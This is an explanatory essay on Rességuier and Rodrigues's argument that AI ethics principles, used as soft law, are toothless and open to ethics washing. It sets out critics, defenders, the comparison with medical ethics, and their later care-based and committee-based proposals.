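# Rességuier and Rodrigues on why AI ethics is toothless and how to give it force

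## What was the article responding to, and what does it claim?

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. In the second half of the 2010s, much of the field's public output consisted of AI ethics principles, which are short lists of values, such as transparency, fairness and responsibility, that companies, governments and other bodies published to guide how AI is made and used. Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues criticize this approach in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, a five-page article published in 2020 in the journal *Big Data & Society* (volume 7, issue 2). Its subtitle is a call to restore "the teeth of ethics".

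Rességuier and Rodrigues both worked at Trilateral Research, a British research company, and the article came out of their work on SIENNA ("Stakeholder-informed ethics for new technologies with high socio-economic and human rights impact"), a project funded by the European Union. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *SIENNA*, a page from a Dutch university network, lists a budget of €4.0 million, thirteen partner organisations and a run of three and a half years from October 2017, with Philip Brey of the University of Twente in charge. The project covered human genomics, human enhancement, and AI and robotics. According to Uppsala University, another partner, it was to deliver proposals for professional ethics codes, for better regulation, and for guidelines to help research ethics committees, which review research projects and can require changes before they go ahead. Rességuier and Rodrigues were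 therefore writing about AI ethics while working on a project meant to produce ethical guidance.

### The wave of principles

The best-known count of AI ethics guidelines is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019), by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of ETH Zurich. They searched the web and followed citations until 23 April 2019, and found 84 documents that contained ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Of these, 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States or the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own.

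Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Dignity appeared in 13 and solidarity in 6.

There was less agreement than these numbers suggest. Jobin and colleagues reached the 68 for justice and fairness by grouping terms as different as "diversity", "redress", "access" and "non-bias". On transparency, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose a system's limits or its use of data. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, whereas the technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. It was also unclear which principle should give way when two conflict, and who should enforce any of them.

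Three of the texts show the range. A High-Level Expert Group set up by the European Commission wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* and presented them on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines contain seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. They came with a list of questions that developers could use to check their own systems.

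The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* came a few weeks later, on 22 May 2019, too late to be included in the Zurich count. It was the first AI standard that governments had agreed among themselves, through an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its five principles include transparency and accountability, and in June 2019 G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it.

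Google's list was older and followed protests by its own employees over Project Maven, in which the company was developing AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018, dozens resigned the next month, and the company announced its principles on 7 June. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It listed seven principles and four kinds of application that it promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". But Google had written the promise, would interpret it, and could withdraw it. In February 2025 it removed the vows on weapons and surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not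 to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

Lawyers call texts of this kind soft law, meaning rules or standards that are meant to guide conduct but that no court or regulator enforces. Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe, point out that such documents can still persuade people and can influence decisions much as binding rules do. By February 2020 they had found 116 of them, excluding those from intergovernmental bodies such as the OECD. Their search rules differed from those of the earlier count of 84, so the difference doesn't measure growth. They thought the documents useful but warned against treating them as a replacement for binding rules. Private companies have a conflict of interest, they wrote, and might promote self-regulation to bypass the law. By June 2020, the date of their report, official advice already included the central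 worry of Rességuier and Rodrigues's article.

### Ethics washing and ethics shopping

Critics worried about ethics washing, which means using the language or institutions of ethics to look responsible and ward off regulation without changing conduct. They also worried that people would pick whichever of the many available sets of principles suited them best, a practice called ethics shopping.

Both terms appear in the full title of Wagner's (2018) short chapter *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, credits "ethics washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018, and "ethics shopping" to the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. He complains that governments and companies turn to ethics because it is the easy option. "In this world," he writes, "'ethics'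 is the new 'industry self-regulation.'" He recalls a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, an AI company, kept stressing how ethically the firm behaved. The firm had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this.

Wagner's argument about the European Commission is stronger than that single anecdote. The Commission had announced that it would develop ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But the Charter is already law, so the Commission could simply apply it to digital technology. Wagner argues that restating a right as an ethical guideline turns it into a "potential" right. If a company violates that right, the person affected has no legal recourse under the guideline, and the Commission has a reason to legislate only after many public violations. Wagner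 does not reject ethical frameworks altogether, but he lists six minimum conditions for taking one seriously, including independent outside oversight, a justified choice of values, and a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member of the expert group behind the European guidelines. He described the process to the journalists Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, the automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members then pressed for the term "red lines"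 to be removed, and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. By the journalists' count, 26 of the group's 52 members represented companies or their lobby associations, and four were experts in ethics.

Metzinger was already complaining before publication. His slides for a panel at the European Parliament (2019) on 19 March include the line "Ethics Guidelines are strongly industry-dominated". In April he said that corporations had created an "industry" of ethics washing, as Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported. He meant that companies keep an ethical debate going to delay or prevent laws, and he told Klöver and Fanta that politicians sometimes do the same.

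Metzinger was himself a party to the dispute, but Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, also said that the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope had got the term removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. Industry was not responsible for every deletion. A section on long-term risks, such as machine consciousness, was reduced to a footnote after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group over it. In an op-ed, partly reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the result a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best text on the subject in the world. He thought it lacked prohibitions and enforcement.

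The harshest accusation came from Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that technology companies use ethics to escape restrictive law. Ochigame had spent fourteen months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. He distinguishes three things a state can do about a technology: leave everything to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost the industry little, or restrict or ban the technology. Technology companies, he writes, support the first two and oppose bans, and talk of "ethical AI" allows them to hold this position. Large firms may even prefer a mild law to none, since they can more easily pay for the staff to comply with it. His accusation is therefore narrower than the usual charge that companies want no law at all.

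Ochigame had documents for part of this. In late 2018 the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded, asked its academic members to contribute to a statement on a Californian bill that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their own research that courts should not use such tools. The draft statement treated the matter as a technical problem that better data could solve, and the colleagues urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito stayed, but complained privately to a financier that "they water down stuff we try to say". The emails are good evidence that insiders saw the problem at the time, but weaker evidence of a corporate motive in this instance because, as Ochigame notes, none of the big firms in the Partnership sold pretrial tools. His larger thesis, that a corporate lobby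 created an academic field, rests more on who funded whom than on anything in the emails.

### Two claims

Rességuier and Rodrigues partly side with the critics in this debate. In the abstract of *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* they write that AI ethics is largely ineffective, "trapped in an 'ethical principles' approach", and therefore easy to manipulate, especially by industry. But their thesis contains two claims that should be considered separately.

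One of the article's claims is that when ethics is used in place of law, the parties that law would have constrained can misuse ethics for their own purposes. This is the charge of ethics washing, and Wagner, Metzinger and Ochigame had all supplied material for it.

The other claim is about loss. An ethics that copies law, as a set of rules in a softer form, gives up what ethics does best. Pär Segerdahl, a philosopher at Uppsala who summarised the article on his university's Ethics Blog, takes this to be the more serious of the two charges. In his summary, the authors hold that a "law conception of ethics", the view of ethics as a set of binding commands, does not help anyone think clearly about new situations, and that AI needs an ethics which keeps renewing people's ability to see what is new. (Segerdahl's research centre was a partner in SIENNA, so he is a sympathetic reader.)

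Either claim could be true without the other. If every company sincerely kept to its principles, there would be no abuse, yet an engineer who conscientiously worked through the list might still overlook a harm that nobody had thought to put on it. If a parliament passed a strict law on AI, principles would no longer be standing in for law, but people who still treated ethics as a matter of writing lists could miss the same harms as before. The two claims also need different support. Testimony about lobbying and deleted red lines is relevant to the claim about abuse, but it doesn't show that principles make people worse at noticing things. For that, Rességuier and Rodrigues need an argument about what ethics is. Wagner had come close to making one when he wrote that ethics itself suffers once people treat it as an alternative to regulation, though he was mostly concerned with rights.

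The claim about loss also explains the title. People who call AI ethics toothless usually mean that nobody is penalized for ignoring it. Rességuier and Rodrigues defend ethics. Their abstract begins, "Ethics has powerful teeth, but these are barely being used". They attack one form of ethics, the list of principles used as a substitute for law, but don't conclude that ethics needs penalties or that it is useless.

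Rességuier and Rodrigues were not alone in thinking that ethics needed defending. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, described the word "ethics" as "under siege" in technology policy because people identified it with companies' efforts to regulate themselves. Of the critics, Ochigame gave ethics the smallest role, ending his article in The Intercept by arguing that moral deliberation about computing will stay subordinate to profit until enforceable restrictions exist. If he is right, a more perceptive ethics would change little by itself, and legislation would have to come first.

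## Why do the authors think ethics modelled on law fails?

The phrase "law conception of ethics" comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) argued that philosophers should give up the concepts of moral obligation and moral duty, and the special moral sense of "ought", if psychologically possible. She called these "survivals" from an earlier conception of ethics that most people no longer held. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *G. E. M. Anscombe (1919—2001)* ranks the essay as her most important work in ethics.

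### Anscombe's missing lawgiver

The earlier conception was divine law. According to Anscombe, Aristotle had no concept of moral obligation in this sense. The concept appeared among the Stoics and became common through Christianity, which took its ethical ideas from the Torah. Someone who believes in a divine lawgiver can explain "you ought not to lie" as meaning that God forbids lying. Similarly, "you must file a tax return" makes sense as long as some state has passed a tax law. If the state disappeared and people went on telling each other that they must file, "must" would sound as solemn as before, but nobody could say who required it. Anscombe thought something like this had happened to the moral "ought".

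Anscombe also thought that nothing could easily take the lawgiver's place. Immanuel Kant had proposed that people give the moral law to themselves. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *GEM Anscombe a snapshot*, she rejected this as nonsense, because a law people impose on themselves cannot bind them, and she expected no good ethical code from people who took their orders from tradition, the majority or nature. She preferred words such as "unjust", which describe an act without implying that anyone has forbidden it. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *G. E. M. Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy"* (2022), many philosophers followed her lead by developing virtue ethics, which starts from the question of what a good person is like.

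In a follow-up essay, *Ethics as attention to context*, Rességuier and Rodrigues (2021) describe the law conception as a view of ethics as a softer "replica" of the law. Their examples of AI ethics documents that reflect this view include the European guidelines, the OECD recommendation and Google's principles.

Rességuier and Rodrigues's complaint differs from Anscombe's. She asked what a command can mean when nobody issues it, whereas AI principles have known issuers but no authority that can hold anyone to them. The two complaints are closest when a company writes principles for itself, as Google did, and so is both lawgiver and subject. Anscombe thought this arrangement could bind nobody, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. But a reader can agree with Rességuier and Rodrigues about AI principles and still think Anscombe was wrong about "ought".

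### From soft rules to a substitute for law

The argument that ethics has become a substitute for law has four steps:

1. AI ethics principles take the form of rules. They tell developers in general terms what to do, as a statute might.
2. Nobody penalises a company for breaking them.
3. Companies prefer principles to law, because law might draw hard lines and principles leave leeway.
4. Companies and governments then offer the principles in place of law.

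Rességuier and Rodrigues conclude that ethics becomes a weak form of regulation, used by those who have an interest in avoiding a strong one.

The claim that principles are rules in form is conceptual and depends on what counts as a rule. Some principles are borderline. For example, Google's principle that AI should be socially beneficial is closer to a hope than to a rule a judge could apply. The principles lack penalties partly by definition, since they are soft law. But a company can suffer in other ways, such as when staff resign, and how much it suffers is an empirical question.

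The 2021 essay supports its claims about what companies prefer, and what they do with principles, mainly by citing other critics, including Wagner and two campaigning organisations, Article 19 and Access Now. A dispute in Quebec provides more direct evidence. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, describe a bill of June 2019 that would have extended the licensing of engineers to some computer systems. A coalition that included Microsoft and the company Element AI lobbied against the licence and proposed certification for "critical software" instead. These companies faced a real legal constraint and asked for a looser one. They also had a reasonable objection because, as Delacroix and Wagner say, the bill was so broad that it could have covered almost any computing system.

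Some evidence counts against the claim that large firms generally prefer ethics to law. Delacroix and Wagner note that Microsoft had called for regulation of facial recognition, and Facebook for regulation of harmful content and privacy. These calls fit better with Ochigame's narrower accusation that large firms welcome mild laws and oppose bans.

The claim that principles have taken the place of law is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what would have happened without the principles. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute writes in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that companies' ethical declarations give policy-makers "a reason not to pursue new regulation". That is plausible, but policy-makers can have a reason and not act on it. Clear proof would be a legislature that was ready to regulate and held back because of the principles.

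### Google's advisory council

Google briefly tried to add outside advice to its principles. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to complement its internal procedures for applying the principles (Walker, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, 2019). The council's eight members included William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state, and Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company (VentureBeat, *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges*, 2019). Google planned four meetings, starting in April, and a summary report by the end of the year. The agenda included facial recognition and fairness in machine learning (Exeter College, *Professor Floridi appointed to Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council*, 2019).

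MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reports that by 1 April almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others had signed a letter against the council's membership. A petition demanded the removal of one member, Kay Coles James, whom Bietti (2021), in a later version of *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls an "anti-LGBT advocate". Bietti says 2,556 Google workers signed the petition. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, saying it "can't function as we wanted".

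The council would have had little power even if it had survived. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, says that it was to judge whether projects broke Google's principles but could not veto or halt them. Google (2019) promised even less in the council's founding document, asking it to consider "complex challenges" and offer a range of perspectives "to inform our work". Google could therefore have gone ahead with a product even if a member had told it that the product violated the principles.

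This case supports the claim that nobody with authority stood behind the principles. It is much weaker evidence that ethics was substituting for law, since no particular law was pending that the council could have displaced. It is also some evidence against the idea that companies face no consequences, because public protest forced Google to retreat within days. But the protesters objected to who sat on the council. For Bietti, the diversity of such a board matters less than whether its decisions can constrain what Google does for profit, and choosing eight different members would not have changed the council's power to do that.

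### What gives medical ethics its force

AI principles look much like those of medical ethics. Principlism, which settles moral questions by applying a few general principles, is best known from medicine, where the usual four are autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The European expert group based its guidelines on a similar four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Medical principles influence how doctors act, so Mittelstadt asks what medicine has that AI development lacks.

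One difference between medicine and AI development is that doctors are supposed to share the aim of promoting the patient's health. They also owe patients a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in their best interests. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. Ethical decisions therefore become a competition between interests.

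Medicine also has long-standing standards of good and bad practice, which it has revised after its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines, share no such history, and may never learn whom their decisions hurt.

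Medicine also has methods for getting from a principle to a decision. Clinicians rarely invoke the principles themselves, but work within hospital policies and draw on earlier cases, and ethics committees deal with difficult cases. A developer told that a system must be "fair" has to choose among conflicting meanings of the word, usually without comparable help.

Finally, patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. The main professional associations in computing, the ACM and the IEEE, can only expel a member, who can then keep working as before. Mittelstadt proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police.

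Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine creates a difficulty for Rességuier and Rodrigues. Medical principles are just as general and rule-like as AI principles, yet they carry weight. If Mittelstadt is right, AI principles are easy to abuse because they lack institutions around them, not because of their form. Rességuier and Rodrigues can still say that the form does a different harm by making people less attentive to what the rules leave out. Mittelstadt offers some support for this when he reports that professionals often treat codes as a checklist and don't reflect on them.

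Medicine did not always have these institutions either, and lawyers have accused it of letting ethics stand in for law. Delacroix and Wagner trace the British case. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 court case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did, even if the judge disagrees. The legal scholars Foster and Miola objected that the law was handing its responsibility over to professional ethics, which is close to what Rességuier and Rodrigues say about AI. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, acquired "regulatory teeth" only relatively recently. Until 1995 its guidance on conduct mainly listed the misbehaviour for which doctors could lose their registration. After that it began to set out what good practice requires.

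Delacroix and Wagner think computing could develop in a similar way. Wagner had earlier called ethics an escape from regulation, but here he and Delacroix present it as regulation's "critical best friend". They see ethics as the open question of how to live. In their view, people need law because powerful actors can narrow the available answers, and they need ethics to question the constraints that law imposes. They want professional bodies to write standards with the public and to punish members who break them. They add that such bodies depend on strong state regulation, so nobody can use them as an excuse for self-regulation.

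### What readers have made of the argument

Munn draws a much harsher conclusion than Rességuier and Rodrigues. He calls AI principles meaningless, because companies can define words like "justice" to suit their products, and isolated, because the industry and the education of its engineers largely ignore ethics. He also calls them toothless, citing Rességuier and Rodrigues. He concludes that the principles are useless and even a "dangerous distraction" that diverts money and people from more effective work.

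Munn disagrees with Rességuier and Rodrigues partly because he defines ethics differently. Following dictionaries, he takes it to be "a set of moral principles". On that definition, the failure of the principles is the failure of ethics. Rességuier and Rodrigues deny that ethics is a set of principles, so they can accept much of his evidence and still want more ethics. His charge of distraction also assumes that the effort spent on principles would otherwise have gone somewhere better, and their argument doesn't need that assumption.

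Defenders of guidelines can reply to Munn that a guideline isn't flawed because it lacks enforcement, since enforcement can come from elsewhere. Guidelines can develop into technical standards, which can then underpin laws. Companies can certify that they meet a standard, as manufacturers do when they put the CE mark on goods sold in the European Union. A company can also make a legally binding announcement that it follows certain guidelines, which makes it liable if it doesn't.

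This is a good answer to the claim that guidelines are useless, but a weaker one to the argument about substitution. Manufacturers take the CE mark seriously because European law requires it for many products and the authorities can act against false marking. Where no law backs a certificate, a company has to accept liability voluntarily. If companies like principles because they leave leeway, few will do so.

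Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) offer a more modest defence of guidelines in *AI Ethics Guidelines: Time to Include Animals*, which argues that guidelines should cover sentient animals. To critics who call guidelines worthless, they answer that people easily overlook animals, and that repeated mentions in guidelines would make animals more visible to developers and regulators. They also point out that legislators often draw on existing voluntary codes, as the EU did for its AI Act, so an interest included in guidelines is more likely to get into law. This is evidence against the simple view that guidelines substitute for law, because here guidelines came before a law and contributed to it.

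Another of their examples is weaker. They say that Google's employees cited the company's pledges, including its promise not to build weapons, when they protested against Project Maven. But Google made that promise after the employees' petition, so the petitioners can only have appealed to older slogans such as "don't be evil".

Coghlan and colleagues concede that many companies, perhaps most, will take their responsibilities to animals seriously only when the law requires it. They cite Rességuier and Rodrigues twice, once among the critics of guidelines and once for the view that people can both discuss what voluntary guidelines should contain and campaign for enforceable law. The second citation fits Rességuier and Rodrigues's 2021 essay, in which they propose to "complement" the principles-based approach and grant that it has value.

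Bietti worries about the opposite mistake, which she calls "ethics bashing". Critics who see companies misuse the word "ethics" may dismiss moral philosophy as well, or treat ethics and law as rival options. She thinks this misunderstands law, because people make moral judgements when they write and interpret laws. It also leaves the critics without a basis for their own complaint, because calling a corporate ethics board a sham that lets a company avoid scrutiny is itself a moral argument.

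She is herself severe about corporate ethics, observing that IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not because of its internal ethics process. Rességuier and Rodrigues avoid the mistake she describes, since they criticise the misuse of ethics in order to defend ethics. But her point about law suggests some caution about their contrast between ethics as perception and law as command. If lawmaking itself involves moral judgement, the contrast can't be very sharp.

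Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Tübingen comes closer to the other half of their case, although he doesn't credit them with it. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, cites their article only for the point that principles lack "reinforcement mechanisms". He argues that AI ethics should pay less attention to principles and more to the character of the people who build AI, much as Anscombe's followers turned from obligation to virtue. His four basic virtues are justice, honesty, responsibility and care. But he gets them by sorting the principles in existing guidelines into groups and asking which virtue would lead a person to satisfy each one. Fairness, for instance, goes under justice, and transparency under honesty. The virtues therefore still serve the principles in those guidelines, and a harm that the guidelines leave out has no obvious place in his scheme.

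Munn and Hagendorff both cite the article for its point that AI ethics lacks enforcement, but that is only half of its argument. The article also claims that something is lost when ethics is modelled on law, and heavy fines would not answer that claim.

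## What do the authors want ethics to do instead?

### Seeing what is new

The "teeth" in the title of Rességuier and Rodrigues's 2020 article refer to a power of perception. *A Rossian Method for Applying Principles in AI* (Andes, Lau and colleagues, 2024) quotes a passage in which they describe ethics as a tool against "cognitive and perceptive inertia", the tendency to see a new situation as though it were a familiar one. They say the value of ethics lies in its "constant renewed ability to see the new". On this view, ethics works when somebody notices that a technology or its setting differs from what came before and that people should therefore behave differently.

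AI keeps producing such situations. Segerdahl mentions new uses of robots, new opportunities for governments and companies to monitor people, and new forms of dependence on technology. According to his summary, the authors think ethicists need to work closely with social scientists to see these changes. He himself adds that ethicists must also question the methods and concepts of their own discipline, because professional competence can cause inertia too.

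In the quoted passage, Rességuier and Rodrigues also say that the turn to ethics should ensure that AI respects "dearly held societal values and norms". So even in 2020 they expected ethics to uphold existing values as well as to notice what was new. They don't explain in the passage how these two jobs fit together, and much of Rességuier's later work is about that problem. Andes and colleagues even treat the passage as support for clearer principles and a method of applying them, although Rességuier and Rodrigues criticise the reliance on principles.

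### Attention to context and power

Rességuier and Rodrigues developed the idea in their 2021 essay, drawing mainly on the ethics of care, a feminist approach that began with Carol Gilligan's work in the 1980s. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (2023) quotes a definition of care as "contextualized responsiveness to particular others", which goes beyond rules and calculations of consequences.

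Care ethicists object that an ethics of principles leaves out particular circumstances by design. Rességuier and Rodrigues illustrate this with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own race, gender or wealth. Rawls wanted to stop people from favouring themselves. But someone behind the veil can't see whom a technology harms, and AI often harms people because of who they are and where they live.

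The essay's best example is the people who prepare, label and check data for AI systems through platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They earn very little and have no social security, while the AI industry pretends that the work is fully automated. A developer could make a system private, transparent and fair to its users without asking who labelled the data.

Facial recognition is a weaker example. The essay cites *Gender Shades*, a study that found facial recognition worked best for white men and worst for black women. That is plainly a failure of fairness, which most AI guidelines already mention. Still, somebody had to think of testing the systems separately by skin colour and gender before anyone could apply the principle.

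Attention to context means looking at how developers built a system, including where the data came from, and at where people will use it. For predictive policing, Rességuier and Rodrigues endorse Peter Asaro's proposal that design teams include critical social scientists and ask what political or economic pressures shaped the crime records. Attention to power means asking who gains from an ethics initiative. Ethicists should consider when self-regulation can work, and should avoid producing tools that help companies misuse ethics. Rességuier and Rodrigues also warn that people with good educations and respected positions are badly placed to notice oppression, which Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein call the "privilege hazard." Many AI developers and ethicists are such people, which is a problem for an ethics that relies on noticing. Rességuier and Rodrigues therefore recommend diverse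 teams and more contact with the communities that AI affects.

Rességuier and Rodrigues acknowledge that their ethics of particular situations seems to rule out general advice. In response, they borrow from Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine, who argued that a healthy organism can set new norms for itself when its surroundings change, as well as conform to existing ones. They want people who work on AI to have a similar "normative capacity", the ability to make and revise norms as well as follow them. They think guidance should enable a developer to work out the right thing to do in her own job, without telling her in advance what it is.

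They think developers already have some of this ability, and cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers agreed that it was important to consider the consequences of new technologies for people and society. It would be hard to disagree with that, so the more useful finding is that 81% of those in AI wanted more opportunities to assess the impact of their products. This suggests that many of them lack time or permission to do so.

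The essay ends with 48 recommendations for six groups, from ethicists to teachers of science and engineering, and many of them recur from one group to the next. Most ask people to engage with, recognise or pay attention to something, and would leave each decision with whoever makes it now. A few would shift some power:

- Companies and policy-makers should protect whistle-blowers and union members.
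- Researchers and developers should consider not building a system if its problems are too severe, and should report harmful projects to regulators or civil society organisations.
- Policy-makers should "require/encourage/mandate" assessments of a system's effects on society, the environment and human rights.
- Companies should set up research ethics committees or appoint AI ethics officers.

The case for protecting whistle-blowers rests on the protests against Project Maven, but a lone engineer with the same objection would be much easier to dismiss than a crowd of colleagues. Only law can protect her reliably, so an ethics of attention depends on law here. The advice about not building a system appears only in the list for researchers and developers, who can rarely cancel a project. It is missing from the list for the AI industry, whose managers can. The essay also lets policy-makers choose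 between encouraging and mandating assessments, which leaves open whether companies have to comply, the problem raised in the 2020 article.

The essay appeared on Open Research Europe, a platform with open peer review. When Rességuier and Rodrigues published a revised version in December 2021, one reviewer had approved the essay and two had approved it with reservations. The reviewers included Marcello Ienca, who had helped count the 84 guidelines.

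### Two ways to judge a lamppost

Andes and colleagues consider a city that wants to install smart lampposts, with cameras that recognise faces and microphones that can detect gunshots. They take the case from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics and judge it by a method based on the work of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, using six principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, explicability and accountability. Each principle gives a reason for or against an action, but a stronger reason can outweigh it. When two principles conflict, people reflect on the case and follow whichever seems intuitively stronger.

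Beneficence counts both for the lampposts, because they could help prevent and solve crimes, and against them, because someone could abuse the recordings. Autonomy also counts against them, since passers-by may not know they are being recorded and there is no clear way to film only those who consent. Andes and colleagues find autonomy the stronger principle in this case and conclude that installing the lampposts seems morally impermissible.

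This answer is clear, but its decisive step rests on intuition, and someone who lives on a street with frequent shootings may have the opposite intuition. Andes and colleagues reply that some moral disagreements may never go away and that their method at least narrows the discussion. The argument from consent also seems to rule out ordinary security cameras, which film passers-by without their consent. Justice is one of the six principles, but Andes and colleagues don't apply it to the lampposts or ask whether the face recognition would make more mistakes with some people than with others.

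Rességuier and Rodrigues don't discuss lampposts, but their essay suggests that the city should begin by finding out which streets would get them and whether the people living there had asked for them. It would also ask whose faces the developers had used to train the face recognition system, how past policing had shaped any list of suspects the system searches, who could listen to the recordings, and who could switch the cameras off. The answers might lead the city to consider each part of the proposal separately. Residents might, for instance, want the gunshot detectors but refuse the face recognition, an option that is easy to miss when the question is whether to allow "smart lampposts".

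But the answers wouldn't settle the matter by themselves. Suppose the city learns that all the lampposts would stand in a poor district with a lot of gun crime. That could be a reason to install them, because the residents need protection more than anyone else, or equally a reason not to, because the police already watch these residents more closely than others. Attention gives the city a better description of its choice and more options, but to choose, the city also needs some view of what it owes the residents, which is the sort of thing a principle states.

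There is some evidence that people can reach decisions about cases without agreeing on principles. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (Van Maanen, 2022) recounts what Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin saw as members of an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. The commissioners had very different backgrounds, yet they usually agreed about what to do in specific cases and began to differ only when they turned to general moral reasoning. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that ethics should revive casuistry, which judges a case by comparing it with similar ones and treats moral rules as holding only in typical conditions. However, the commission's work doesn't support casuistry alone, because it also produced the Belmont Report, which is famous for its principles.

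### Adding norms that people must follow

Rességuier later gave norms a larger place. In her workshop slides, *The need for an interdisciplinary approach to AI research*, Rességuier (2023) divides ethics into norms and an ongoing process of attention and reflection. The process produces and changes norms, which give it structure. She thinks AI ethics has confused the two and so weakened both, leaving norms that are easy to manipulate and reflection that is superficial and doesn't question who has power. In a book chapter, *Power and inequalities*, she connects norms with limiting abuses of power ("power over") and attention with promoting people's capacity to act ("power to").

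She thinks both belong in the work of research ethics committees. Rességuier (2024) explains how in *Research ethics frameworks for artificial intelligence*, an abstract for a computer ethics conference. Committees would hold projects to certain requirements, and funders could withdraw money from projects that didn't meet them, as already happens under the European Union's Horizon Europe programme. The requirements could include red lines to prevent harms such as mass surveillance. To encourage reflection, researchers might be asked to submit a statement about their project's impact on society, or to discuss it with an expert at several stages.

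Rességuier calls these requirements "soft law", but they are soft only in the sense that a funder enforces them instead of a court. Unlike what the 2020 article attacked, they carry a real penalty, since a researcher can lose a grant. Rességuier also expects many of them to come from legislation, namely the EU's AI Act.

She has nevertheless changed her position on whether ethics should issue commands. The 2021 essay described its form of ethics as "not prescriptive or imperative", but in the 2024 abstract she calls for obligations as well as reflection. She also uses "toothless" differently. In 2020 the teeth of ethics were its ability to see the new, but in 2024 she links the charge of toothlessness to "the absence of enforcement mechanisms", as most critics had all along. The change improves her position because it gives principles some of the institutional backing they have in medicine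 and supplies the norms that the city needed in the lamppost case.

But the threat to withdraw funding works only on people who need the money, and large AI companies pay for their own research. Rességuier wants research ethics in industry too, but a company that appoints its own committee can dissolve it, as Google did with its advisory council.

### Ethics committees and the AI Act

*Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a half-day workshop in March 2024 at which researchers and ethics committee members discussed how the University of Oxford reviews AI projects. The participants thought that the existing principles and committees were a good basis but that review might be too slow. For example, the best AI technique for a study might change between its approval and its start. They recommended a panel of specialist advisers, a register of AI studies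 and a "rolling review" of projects likely to change. By the time of the article, the university's central committee was setting up the panel and the register and was still checking whether rolling review would be useful.

Rolling review comes close to Rességuier's idea of constantly renewed attention, and the Oxford participants arrived at it through practical problems. They had less success with the effects of AI research on society and the environment. Kerasidou and colleagues say these were "less easily actioned" and suggest that funders, or the bodies that approve new technologies, might be better placed to judge them. A single workshop isn't enough to show that university committees can't do so. But the 2021 essay was mainly about such effects, so Rességuier may find it easier to get committees to enforce rules than to think about power.

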